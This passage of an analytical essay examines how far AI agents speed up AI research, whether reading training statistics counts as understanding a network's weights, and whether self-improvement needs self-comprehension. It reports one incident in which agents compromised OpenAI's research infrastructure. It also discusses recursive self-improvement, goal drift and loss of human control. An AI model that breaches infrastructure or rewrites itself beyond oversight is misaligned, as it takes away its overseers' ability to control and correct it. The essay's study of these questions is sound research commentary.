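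| Anthropic | About 4 times as much output | Median guess of 130 research staff in March 2026 | People tend to overestimate the benefit |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in August 2026 | Time that agents spent running, in units of eight hours | Counts wasted time too |
| OpenAI | Over $600 per day in August 2026 | The median researcher's use of agents, at the prices customers pay | Rises if researchers switch to a more expensive model |

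Anthropic's 52-fold figure comes from a test it repeats for each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the result is not a real-world training speed-up, and considers the comparisons between models and with the human more informative than the number.

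In this test, Claude relies on running time and the correctness checks. The source doesn't mention any use of internal statistics or any analysis of the trained model. The task is also narrower than autoresearch, because Claude speeds up the same training without looking for a way to train a better model.

Anthropic also describes an agent diagnosing a training failure. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. The fault was in the software running the jobs, so Claude could find it without information about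 the networks being trained.

A separate study comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions where its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction while investigating problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which had access to how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time in April 2026.

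Anthropic chose those moments because the human decisions left room for improvement, which favours the models. On 127 other moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative because both models were tested on the same moments, but the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

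OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents produced by type of work and found notable growth between January and August 2026 in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the agents watched the loss, internal statistics or something else when monitoring runs.

OpenAI researchers' spending on agents is hard to interpret. Median daily spending was close to zero in February, reached about $150 by June, levelled off into July and then rose to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guesses that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a higher price per token.

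OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

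AI can speed up research without starting a process that keeps accelerating. Suppose AI makes research 10% faster, and the better models that result make it faster by a further $r$ times 10%, then by $r^2$ times 10%, and so on. Adding these gains gives

$$10\%\times(1+r+r^2+\dots)=\frac{10\%}{1-r}\qquad\text{if } r<1$$

If $r = 0.5$, the gains total 20%, and progress then depends on people and computers as it did before. If $r$ is 1 or more, each gain is at least as large as the last, and the loop continues until something else limits it.

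Neither company estimates anything like $r$. Their figures mostly cover the first step, how much AI helps with current research, and measure even that indirectly. In Karpathy's experiment, $r$ was zero, because making nanochat train faster didn't change the agent. A company could feed such discoveries back into the process by using them to train the agent's successor. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to do this, with agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas on to larger ones.

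The work that agents can't speed up also limits the gain. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Making 80% of the work 52 times faster would speed up the whole only 4.6-fold, and no speed-up of that 80% could get past 5-fold, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as its agents write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and lists computing power as another limit. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025, but its supply of computing power had also grown, so agents can't be credited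 with the whole increase.

Anthropic replies that AI could speed up progress a great deal even without good judgement about what to study. It thinks most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Engineers arrived at QK normalisation and DeepSeek's clamps in much this way, without needing to understand a network's weights. If agents can do the same work at the largest scale, they could remove many of the obstacles that now slow people down.

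The evidence is thinnest at large scale. In another Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the difference between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

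Training failures are especially difficult for agents that learn from small experiments. Wortsman and colleagues knew what to look for, so they could reproduce the divergence of Google's vision transformer in small models by raising the learning rate until it appeared. An agent that keeps only the changes that lower a small model's loss has no reason to run that experiment. It might keep a change that slightly improves the small model but makes a larger one diverge.

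People can also interrupt the loop. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it imposed further restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but researchers shifted processors to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

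## Does reading statistics count as understanding the weights?

Karpathy's agents keep any change that lowers the loss, whether or not anyone knows why it worked. Human engineers have long done much the same, and in 2017 machine-learning researchers argued in public about whether that was good enough. People on both sides wanted to better understand how networks train. Whether an engineer who reads internal statistics understands a particular network's weights is a separate question, which depends heavily on what "understand" means.

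### Alchemy and steam engines

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won a "test of time" award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a 2007 paper. Rahimi, who worked at Google, said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). According to the Windows on Theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he was complaining that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but people understood very poorly.

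In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. He agreed that researchers needed to understand their methods better, but argued that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought this happened because theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up complicated ones only when they matter in practice. He compared criticising engineers for lacking a theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot, who worked out the limits on its efficiency. He also thought the attitude was dangerous, because it had led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with mathematical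 guarantees, even though neural networks worked.

Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that they had mainly been asking for better experiments, not more mathematics. By "alchemy" they meant a method that produces practical results, and they did not intend it as an insult. They objected to experimentation that consists of beating benchmarks or trying things until one works. They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run on complex systems, and described "because it worked" as "a justification of last resort".

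One of the talk's own examples shows why the reason for a failure matters. The talk presented several failures as signs that gradient descent is unstable, including one where a change in how a program rounded its numbers ruined training. A colleague then found that the new rounding had changed one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to exactly 1. That setting controls how slowly Adam's running average of squared gradients changes. At 1, the average never takes in a new gradient, and the update divides by zero. The failure came from a software bug, so it was not evidence against the optimiser, but an engineer watching only the loss could not have known that.

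Later cases support parts of both positions. Practice came before theory, as LeCun described, in the case of outliers, since LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant preceded a tested explanation, but μP went from theory to practice. Wortsman and colleagues proved no theorem, but their work forcing up the logits of a small network was rigorous by Rahimi and Recht's standard. DeepSeek's clamps were closer to what Rahimi and Recht called alchemy, because they steadied training for reasons DeepSeek's engineers could not fully explain.

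### Features, circuits and symptoms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability ask what the weights of a particular network compute, which neither side in 2017 was asking. According to Simon and colleagues, many of them assume that a network's activations encode intermediate results, called features, and that its layers combine features in structured ways, called circuits. Together the circuits carry out algorithms that people can at least partly follow. The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description. Some researchers hope for a full scientific theory, while others mainly want to make targeted changes in particular cases.

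Anyone who defines understanding this way will regard a norm or a maximum logit as a symptom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives a comparable case from medicine. A randomised trial can establish that a drug helps patients recover without revealing the mechanism by which it acts. Google's comparison of matched runs with and without QK normalisation was a trial of this kind.

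The comparison is slightly unfair to the engineers, because they knew exactly how normalisation acts on the logits. They could describe much of how training failed, but not how the trained network recognises a dog.

Philosophers also disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse included a role for channels in the cell membrane, but left out the molecular processes that open and close them. The philosopher Carl Craver therefore calls it a "mechanism sketch". His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The no-op account of attention sinks is a sketch in Craver's sense. It describes how a head avoids changing a token, but nobody has worked out what makes the sink's value vector shrink during training.

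Complete mechanistic descriptions exist for some tiny networks. Zhang, Khan and Papyan know what every weight does in the two-layer network they designed to average the numbers after a separator, because they chose the weights themselves. Clark and colleagues described one of BERT's heads much less completely. They found that direct objects usually attend to their verbs in that head, but did not explain how the weights recognise objects or verbs. An engineer could not have learned even this much from the norms and maximums that teams track during training.

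### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues accept that aggregate statistics do not reveal meaning, but they think a real science can study them, just as physics is a real science alongside biology.

They require this learning mechanics to start from first principles, meaning the equations that describe training, so any assumption about the weights will eventually need its own derivation. It must be mathematical and make unambiguous quantitative statements, and simple, repeatable measurements must confirm its predictions. It should cover training, internal representations and final weights together, while leaving out most of the detail. They also want it to be intuitive, useful to engineers and explicit about where it stops working.

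One of their better examples concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. Take a loss of $\frac{s}{2}x^2$ with a single weight $x$ and sharpness $s$. The gradient is $sx$, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta s\,x_t=(1-\eta s)\,x_t$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if $|1-\eta s|<1$, which means the sharpness $s$ must be below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a sharpness of 210, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.1, so after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

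When a typical network is trained by gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, its sharpness climbs to about $2/\eta$. Training then continues with the sharpness close to that value instead of diverging. Researchers measured this pattern first and explained part of it later. Once the weights begin to oscillate, the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why realistic networks get sharper to begin with. The theory is also less complete for large language models, which are trained with Adam or similar optimisers on one batch of data at a time.

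Scaling laws meet some of the criteria better than others. Loss falls as a power of model size, data and computation, reliably enough for engineers to use the trend to plan large training runs. But no theory can dependably derive the exponents, so scaling laws resemble Kepler's laws before Newton explained them. μP meets the criteria better because its rules follow from a calculation.

They concede that learning mechanics will be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". For example, they suggest trying to write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixel values. People train networks for this task because such a formula is hard to write, and a theory made of compact formulas is unlikely to describe what the trained network has learned.

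Some of the regularities they list come closer to a network's content than a maximum logit does. In an image classifier, the last internal vectors for each class cluster tightly around one point, and training leaves these points equally far apart, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. The explanation for this pattern involves only the loss function and weight decay. It would be the same for breeds of dog as for makes of car, so the pattern doesn't show what the network has learned about either.

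Another regularity is more informative. Let $\nabla f(x)$ be the list of numbers that give how much a network's output changes with each of its inputs. In many trained networks, the first layer's weights roughly satisfy

$$W_1^{\top}W_1\;\propto\;\text{average of }\nabla f(x)\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}$$

The left side measures how strongly the first layer responds to each input and to each pair of inputs. If the output depends only on the first input, the right side is zero everywhere except in its top-left entry, so the first layer should ignore the other inputs. An engineer could therefore use an aggregate of the weights to learn which inputs a network relies on. The rule is inexact, and researchers have only partly explained it. Knowing which pixels matter is also much less than knowing how the network combines them to identify a dog.

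### The recipe and the result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people understand neural networks best through the rules that train them. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to follow such code in a course. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels able to explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

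They say this is because what the network has learned is hard to compress. A player needs only three rules to be unbeatable at noughts and crosses, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found a comparably short description of how to play Go well, and any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's moves.

Recognising objects is similar, because much of the knowledge it requires is arbitrary. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but no general principle implies either fact. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress a classifier for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even at that size nobody could read the numbers as an explanation.

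The paper also implies a demanding test of whether someone understands trained networks. With a good enough description of how they work, a programmer could write a powerful image recogniser or Go player without training anything. Zhang, Khan and Papyan could do this for averaging numbers, but nobody can do it for a language model.

Engineers plot histograms of activations and gradients to see whether learning has stalled for some trivial reason, and then adjust the learning rate or another setting. Lillicrap and Kording write that these analyses "do not provide a path to a meaningful understanding of the computations". They also thought, seven years ago, that interpretability research was far from helping anyone build better-performing networks. Simon and colleagues have since cited many interpretable mechanisms that researchers have found in large models, but they still describe the field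 as mostly qualitative.

Lillicrap and Kording may overrate how well people understand the training rules. Google's engineers could read every line of the code that trained their vision transformer, and the growth of its attention logits followed from that code and the data. Yet training still diverged at 8 billion parameters, and they had to measure the network's internals to explain why. Engineers can know a training program thoroughly and still be unable to predict what it will do, and monitoring helps them predict it.

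Lillicrap and Kording also object to borrowing from physics. Temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are identical and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They therefore argue that no compact summary could reproduce what a brain computes in a complicated world, and they think the same is true of trained networks.

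Simon and colleagues could accept much of this, because they mostly want to summarise how networks train, and for that purpose weights often behave as if they were interchangeable. For example, the μP calculation treats all the weights in a matrix alike and still gives the right size for the activations.

Outliers are an exception. Suppose six of a token's 4,096 entries have a size of 60 and the rest have a size of 1. The average is about 1.09, which looks normal, but the six entries can still ruin 8-bit rounding. An engineer will find them only by checking the maximum of each dimension separately. In a gas, by contrast, no six molecules determine the temperature.

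### What would have happened otherwise

Philosophers of science have tried to define explanation and understanding for any field. For Woodward (1997), an explanation must answer "what if things had been different" questions. It needs a rule that connects causes to an outcome and still predicts the outcome correctly when someone changes the causes. Hitchcock and Woodward require that the change affect the outcome only through the cause in question.

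Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate, which affects every weight. They also rescaled the queries and keys of a small network, which by this standard is much closer to a clean intervention. There is no such evidence that a monitoring server helped the Step 3.5 Flash run, because there was no comparison run.

Woodward also thinks that a rule explains more if it holds under a wider range of changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Hooke's law, which gives the force of a stretched spring only until the spring breaks, with Newton's law of gravitation, which holds over a vast range of masses and distances.

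The arithmetic of QK-Clip holds for any transformer without query or key biases. The rule that large logits cause harm is more like Hooke's law, which holds only within a limited range. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct works well with logits far above the level that harmed a small network.

On its own, this standard may be too easy to meet. Anyone with all of a network's weights can answer any what-if question about its output by changing an input or a weight and running the network again, yet having all the weights has not made researchers feel that they understand the network. Critics object more generally that the account always favours the lowest level of detail.

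de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, offer a way round this by tying understanding to whether scientists find a theory intelligible, which depends on context and can change over time. Henk de Regt later developed the idea in a book, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* sets out his criteria. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". They understand a phenomenon if they can explain it with such a theory and the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence.

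By this standard, engineers understand runaway logits fairly well. Someone who knows the attention formula can foresee that growing weights will sharpen a head's attention and that a very sharp head will learn slowly. But nobody can look at a language model's weights and foresee how it will continue a sentence without running it.

The reviewer objects that a just-so story could also meet de Regt's criteria, since it can be easy to grasp, consistent and in line with the known facts. Dettmers's untested suggestion that transformers have two streams of processing might be one. The no-op account was also untested until Bondarenko and colleagues trained new models to check its predictions. Combining de Regt's criteria with Woodward's demand for interventions would therefore exclude many just-so stories.

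*A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (de Jong and De Haro, 2025) proposes a less demanding standard for technology. People have technological understanding if they can use a device to achieve an aim and can roughly predict what it will do before they try it. How much they need to predict depends on their role. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it but not to repair it. So far the account applies directly only to physical devices, and de Jong and De Haro think extending it to software will take more work.

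If their standard does extend to training, it distinguishes statistical monitoring from the purest form of black-box tuning. Moonshot's engineers could calculate how QK-Clip would change a head before they ran it. An agent that tries 700 changes and keeps the 20 that work can succeed without predicting any results, though one that chooses its experiments well must be predicting some of them.

de Jong and De Haro point out that the object of technological understanding is strictly the aim and not the device. In this sense, Moonshot's engineers understood how to train a trillion-parameter model with Muon without divergence. They could understand that without understanding the finished model.

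*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that Carl Hempel considered understanding a psychological by-product of science, irrelevant to the philosophy of science. Anyone who agrees with him can skip the question of whether reading statistics counts as understanding and ask what engineers can do with each statistic.

### How the cases compare

The table applies the standards above to the main cases. The loss is included for comparison, although it is not an internal statistic.

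| What engineers measured | Does it predict new cases? | Does it support an intervention? | Do they know why it works? | Does it reveal what the network computes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss spikes in PaLM | No | Yes: rollbacks and skipped batches | No, though a later theory points to Adam | No |
| Largest attention logit | Yes: one divergence, at 4.8 billion parameters | Yes: QK normalisation and QK-Clip | Mostly: the formula explains the repairs, but the causes of the growth are less certain | No |
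| Outlier features | Partly: 8-bit rounding hurt OPT badly but BLOOM much less | Yes: LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant | Yes for rounding, while a tested cause of the outliers came later | No |
| Attention sinks | Partly: losing the first token hurt all four model families, but by very different amounts | Yes: StreamingLLM | Partly: explanations of the sinks still compete | A little, when researchers also measure value vectors and alter the sinks |
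| Activation sizes under μP | Yes: good learning rates for wider models | Yes: a separate rule for each kind of weight | Mostly: the theory does not explain why copying works at modest widths | No |
| Rank of attention updates | Yes, in runs with an artificial fault | Untested, but it directs engineers to attention | Yes: biased rounding errors build up in a few directions | No |
| Similarity of router weights | No | No | Engineers know why it fails: a shift shared by all experts does not affect routing | No |

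The answers in different columns are fairly independent. Google's engineers could repair PaLM without being able to explain the problem. Huang and colleagues explained their warning sign before anyone had tested a repair based on it. A good repair also doesn't require a reliable forecast, since SmoothQuant worked on both OPT and BLOOM.

The largest logit and μP do best. They meet much of what Woodward, de Regt and Simon and colleagues ask for, so they are more than blind trial and error. A mechanist can accept this and still object that the last column is almost entirely negative. The chip study would get a mostly negative answer there too.

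### Kinds of network and particular networks

Much of the disagreement goes away once people specify whether they want to understand how networks of a certain kind train or what one particular network's weights compute. The first four columns of the table concern training, and the last column concerns what the weights compute.

Someone can know the statistics of a network's weights without understanding what the weights do. Suppose a trained language model represents "cat" and "dog" as single tokens, and an engineer swaps the two words' rows in both the embedding matrix and the matrix that produces the output logits. Reordering a matrix's rows doesn't change its norm or singular values. But when a user asks which animal barks, the model that used to answer "dog" will now answer "cat". Someone who had recorded only those statistics could not detect the change.

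This follows from the generality that makes such statistics useful. The limit that QK normalisation puts on logits holds for image and language models, and for valuable and useless heads, because its derivation doesn't depend on what a head is for. Engineers can therefore apply it to a network they have never seen. For the same reason, it can't help them distinguish between two networks of the same design that have learned different things.

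Researchers would still need the statistics even if they knew what a network computes. With a full account of every head in a half-trained model, they would know which head finds the verb for each object. But to predict whether that head's logits will grow out of control over the next 10,000 steps, they would also need to know how the optimiser changes the weights.

Reading statistics can therefore count as understanding how networks train, especially when a theory or a controlled experiment supports the interpretation. It is not a mechanistic understanding of the weights, though it can provide clues. For example, Fesser and colleagues could not tell from the lengths of value vectors alone which sinks in a vision model were no-ops, but the lengths gave them specific hypotheses to test.

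Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of training will eventually help explain what interpretability researchers find, much as evolution helps biologists explain the organs they dissect. For example, it might establish when features correspond to fixed directions in a network's activations, as interpretability researchers often assume they do. Some research already connects the two fields by studying how induction heads form during training. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

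## Does self-improvement require an AI to comprehend its own weights?

Engineers can learn a lot about how networks train without knowing what any particular network's weights compute, and an AI could presumably learn the same things. Some people doubt that this would be enough for it to improve itself. Their argument, which they usually state more loosely, runs like this:

1. An AI can make large gains only if it understands the thing it changes.
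2. To improve itself, it has to change its trained weights.
3. Trained weights resist comprehension, by the AI as much as by people.
4. Its self-improvement will therefore stall.

The premises come from writers who were mostly discussing something else, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

### Where the premises come from

A well-known argument that progress depends on understanding comes from a 2011 article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by 2045. In the extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they say that nobody can write the necessary software without a "scientifically deep understanding of cognition". They thought a "complexity brake" slows progress towards this understanding, because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated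 theories as they study a natural system more deeply.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045. He applied the complexity brake to both brain science and AI research. His claims about the speed of progress were only qualitative, and AI Impacts found too little support in the article to judge them.

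Allen and Greaves asked when people would build a human-level AI, and their "complexity brake" is a slowdown in scientists' progress. They did not discuss whether a network could improve itself by studying its own weights.

That idea is closer to the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2007 text quoted in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". If such an AI invented a better way to store and retrieve memories and could install it in itself, it would do all its later work with a better memory, including the next redesign. Yudkowsky therefore expected very fast progress rather than a stall.

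The stall comes from applying his picture to neural networks as they turned out to be. A sceptic on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that a seed AI was supposed to read its own source code and fix the flaws, but training produces weights that nobody designed and that do not divide neatly into parts the way good software does. The sceptic therefore doubted that seed-AI improvement applies to deep learning, at least until long after AI has become dangerous in other ways. The sceptic still expected AI to help train better successors, at a pace limited by the cost of each training run.

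A commenter on the LessWrong post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* makes a more extreme claim, that no network could ever comprehend itself. The commenter reasons that because large networks pack in more features than they have room to represent separately, a network would need a larger network to reflect on itself, and that network would need a larger one still. The original poster replies that researchers already interpret networks piece by piece, starting with parts such as induction heads.

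The reply is a good one, because an AI agent can take notes and so doesn't need to hold a whole network in mind at once, as the regress assumes. An agent that could read a million weights at a time would get through a trillion-weight model in a million readings, which is slow but doesn't require a larger network. Lillicrap and Kording identified a more serious obstacle. If what a network has learned can't be compressed, the agent's notes might end up about as long as the weights and no easier to use.

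### Producing intelligence without understanding it

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied to Allen that people can scan and simulate a system they do not understand. He expected a sufficiently detailed model of a brain to think, even if nobody knew how. Allen had objected that a scan would have to capture how a brain functions over time as well as its structure. Cannon agreed, but saw no reason to think scanning would improve only in spatial detail.

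Even if Cannon is right, his method produces a copy of a brain, not a better one. Chalmers (2010) had already distinguished copying intelligence from improving it in *The Singularity*, which calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers thought machine learning probably would be extendible, since people could improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

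People can extend a method without understanding what it produces, although they may have to understand why it fails. For example, Google's team had to find out why its vision transformer diverged before it could train a larger one, but it didn't need to know what the attention heads responded to.

Yudkowsky now argues that producing intelligence doesn't require understanding it. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, gives two examples. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and gradient descent has produced recent AI without requiring people to understand intelligence. The supplement concludes that understanding "may or may not be helpful in practice". This is consistent with his earlier work on seed AI, because the new argument is about whether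 people can build a superhuman AI, not how that AI might rewrite itself.

The examples of evolution and gradient descent refute the claim that intelligence can arise only from understanding. They are weaker against the argument about self-improvement, because both are very resource-intensive searches, and gradient descent also depends on people to choose the data, the loss and the shape of the network. Chalmers uses evolution more cautiously. He argues that if a process without forethought could produce human intelligence, people should in principle be able to produce it much faster by using forethought. On that view, intelligent choices save time but aren't necessary for the result.

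### Rewriting oneself and training a successor

In 2025, people on LessWrong debated whether automated AI research should count as recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky had used the term for a single AI rewriting the computation it runs on, but many people now use it for any AI that does AI research. The main argument for separating the two is that only rewriting its own computation requires an AI to be transparent to itself.

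Suppose an AI discovers that its working memory is too small for research. An introspective AI would find the part of itself responsible, enlarge it, and plan its next change with the larger memory. An AI doing automated research might be just as aware of the problem without knowing how to fix it by editing itself directly. Like human researchers, it would collect data, adjust settings, design training tasks and test whether the next model remembers more.

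Those who draw the distinction expect the two to differ in other ways too:

| | Introspective self-improvement | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI changes | The computation it runs on | Usually another model's training |
| Must it understand its own weights? | Yes | No |
| Speed | Probably very fast, because each change helps with the next one immediately | Slower, but still a substantial speed-up |
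| Keeping its goals | Possibly easier, if it knows how its weights encode them | Harder, because each successor might have different goals |

They do not find automated research reassuring, since they expect either route to end in a loss of human control by default.

The claim about speed is plausible. Direct changes to weights can be quick, as QK-Clip and SmoothQuant show, whereas training a large model takes trillions of tokens. An AI that knew which changes would make it more capable could skip most of the training a successor would otherwise need. But neither method involves that kind of knowledge. A critic of the distinction also pointed out that AI has so far advanced through computing power, human research and experiments, and that editing models directly has contributed little.

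The claim about goals is harder to assess. SmoothQuant preserves a model's goals only because it preserves the whole computation, apart from rounding. A change that adds an ability has to alter the computation, and developers could not tell from aggregate statistics whether it had also altered the goals. For example, swapping the entries for "cat" and "dog" in a matrix leaves its norm unchanged. Developers would have to test the new model's behaviour or find out what its weights compute, which supports the worry about successors.

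*AI self-improvement is possible*, another LessWrong post, argues that an AI is unlikely to preserve its goals reliably in any case. Adults have different values from children, and people often do things that they expect to change their values, such as going to college or having a child. According to the post, an AI's goals will drift further the more it improves itself. But people cannot inspect how their brains encode their values, so their example is weak evidence about an AI that could inspect its own. It is better evidence that a capable agent might not try to keep its goals fixed.

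### What an AI would have to understand

The cases of statistical monitoring are most relevant to the premise that large gains require understanding what is being changed. QK-Clip and SmoothQuant both change weights without any account of what those weights compute. Ordinary training does the same on a much larger scale, since each step of gradient descent changes billions of weights using only the slope of the loss.

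A defender can reply that the engineers understood a good deal. Moonshot's team knew the formula for attention, and SmoothQuant's designers knew exactly how rounding works. This is true, but the argument then depends on which kind of understanding it requires:

| What the AI must understand | Do large gains require it? | Is it out of reach? |
|---|---|---|
| How networks of its kind train | Often, at least in part | No: people already understand some of it |
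| What its own weights compute | No, judging by how people improve models now | Mostly, for now |

The argument works only if self-improvement requires a kind of understanding that the AI can't get. An AI does need some understanding of how networks train, but it can get that. Understanding its own weights is mostly out of reach, but people have made large gains without that understanding.

The most demanding version of the premise would require an AI to prove that a change will help before making it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would work this way. Nobody had built one when Chalmers wrote about it in 2010, and he saw large practical obstacles. Karpathy's agents instead tried a change and kept it if the loss fell. Testing can replace understanding when the tests need few resources and measure what matters.

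A better reply for the defender is that these improvements were not "large". Most of the repairs, such as QK normalisation and SmoothQuant, prevented a failure or reduced the memory or compute a model needs, and did not teach a model anything new. Gated attention raised benchmark scores, but only modestly.

Reductions in training time can still add up. Metacritic Capital's *Recursive self-improvement*, an investor newsletter, quotes an account of a public effort to train the smallest version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In early 2024 this took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 processors. By January 2025 it took three minutes, thanks to many changes, including Muon and QK normalisation. The listed changes to the network's design, optimiser and arithmetic apply to any model of this kind, whatever it has learned. The time then stayed near three minutes until July.

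A company that could train the same model for a fifteenth of the cost could spend the savings on a larger model or more data, which usually makes the model more capable. But a record set on a small model may not carry over to a large one. Preventing failures can also make models more capable indirectly, since a design that diverges at 8 billion parameters can't benefit from being larger.

People also supplied most of the judgement. Dettmers and colleagues chose the cutoff for an outlier, Moonshot set the limit on logits, and Xiao and colleagues noticed what was odd about the first token. The software applied a measurement that someone had already recognised as important. An AI working without people would have to make such choices itself, which takes research skill but not knowledge of its own weights. The examples don't establish that current agents have enough of that skill.

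### Whether an AI has to edit its weights

*AI self-improvement is possible* lists five basic ways for a larger system to manage a neural network within it, and only one of them changes the weights directly:

| What the system controls | Example | Does it edit weights directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and basic design | Learning rate, number of layers | No |
| Connections between parts | Choosing which experts process a token | No |
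| What the network trains towards | A small network learning to copy a larger one's output probabilities | No |
| Weights | One network generating the weights of another | Yes |
| Tools | Looking things up in a database, running code | No |

The indirect methods do not all work well. According to the post, networks that control another network's learning rate have done no better than optimisers such as Adam that use simple formulas. Training a small network to copy a larger one's probabilities does help the small one, partly because the probabilities given to plausible wrong answers carry useful information. This training changes the small network's weights without anyone having to decide what any weight should be.

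Even the direct method can work without comprehension. Networks that generate other networks' weights have been hard to get working, but the post cites a success with 3D shapes. Researchers trained many small networks, each to represent one shape, and then trained a generator on their weights. The generator learned from these examples to produce weights for such networks, much as an image generator learns to produce pictures.

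The post also argues that people improve themselves in this indirect way. Someone learning a new game may progress faster by first pretending it is a familiar one. They choose what to practise and how to think about it without knowing anything about the synapses that change as a result. The post uses the length of human childhood and the speed of electronics to estimate that an AI could bootstrap itself from below human level to human level in five minutes to a day. That estimate deserves little weight because it assumes that engineers could reproduce whatever children's brains do.

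Defining self-improvement as only an AI editing its own weights could save the premise, but the argument would then cover one narrow activity and give no reason to expect automated research to stall. Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion requires only that each system create a more intelligent successor. He shows that his argument works without any general measure of intelligence. It needs some ability, such as programming, where systems that are better at it can create systems that are better still. None of them has to know how its own weights produce that ability.

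### Could an AI read weights better than people can?

The premise that weights are hard to understand is the best supported of the three, but it may not remain true. People understand some tiny networks completely and parts of larger ones. An AI might get further, because it could examine millions of small circuits without tiring. OpenAI used GPT-4 to interpret parts of the much smaller GPT-2 before *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* appeared.

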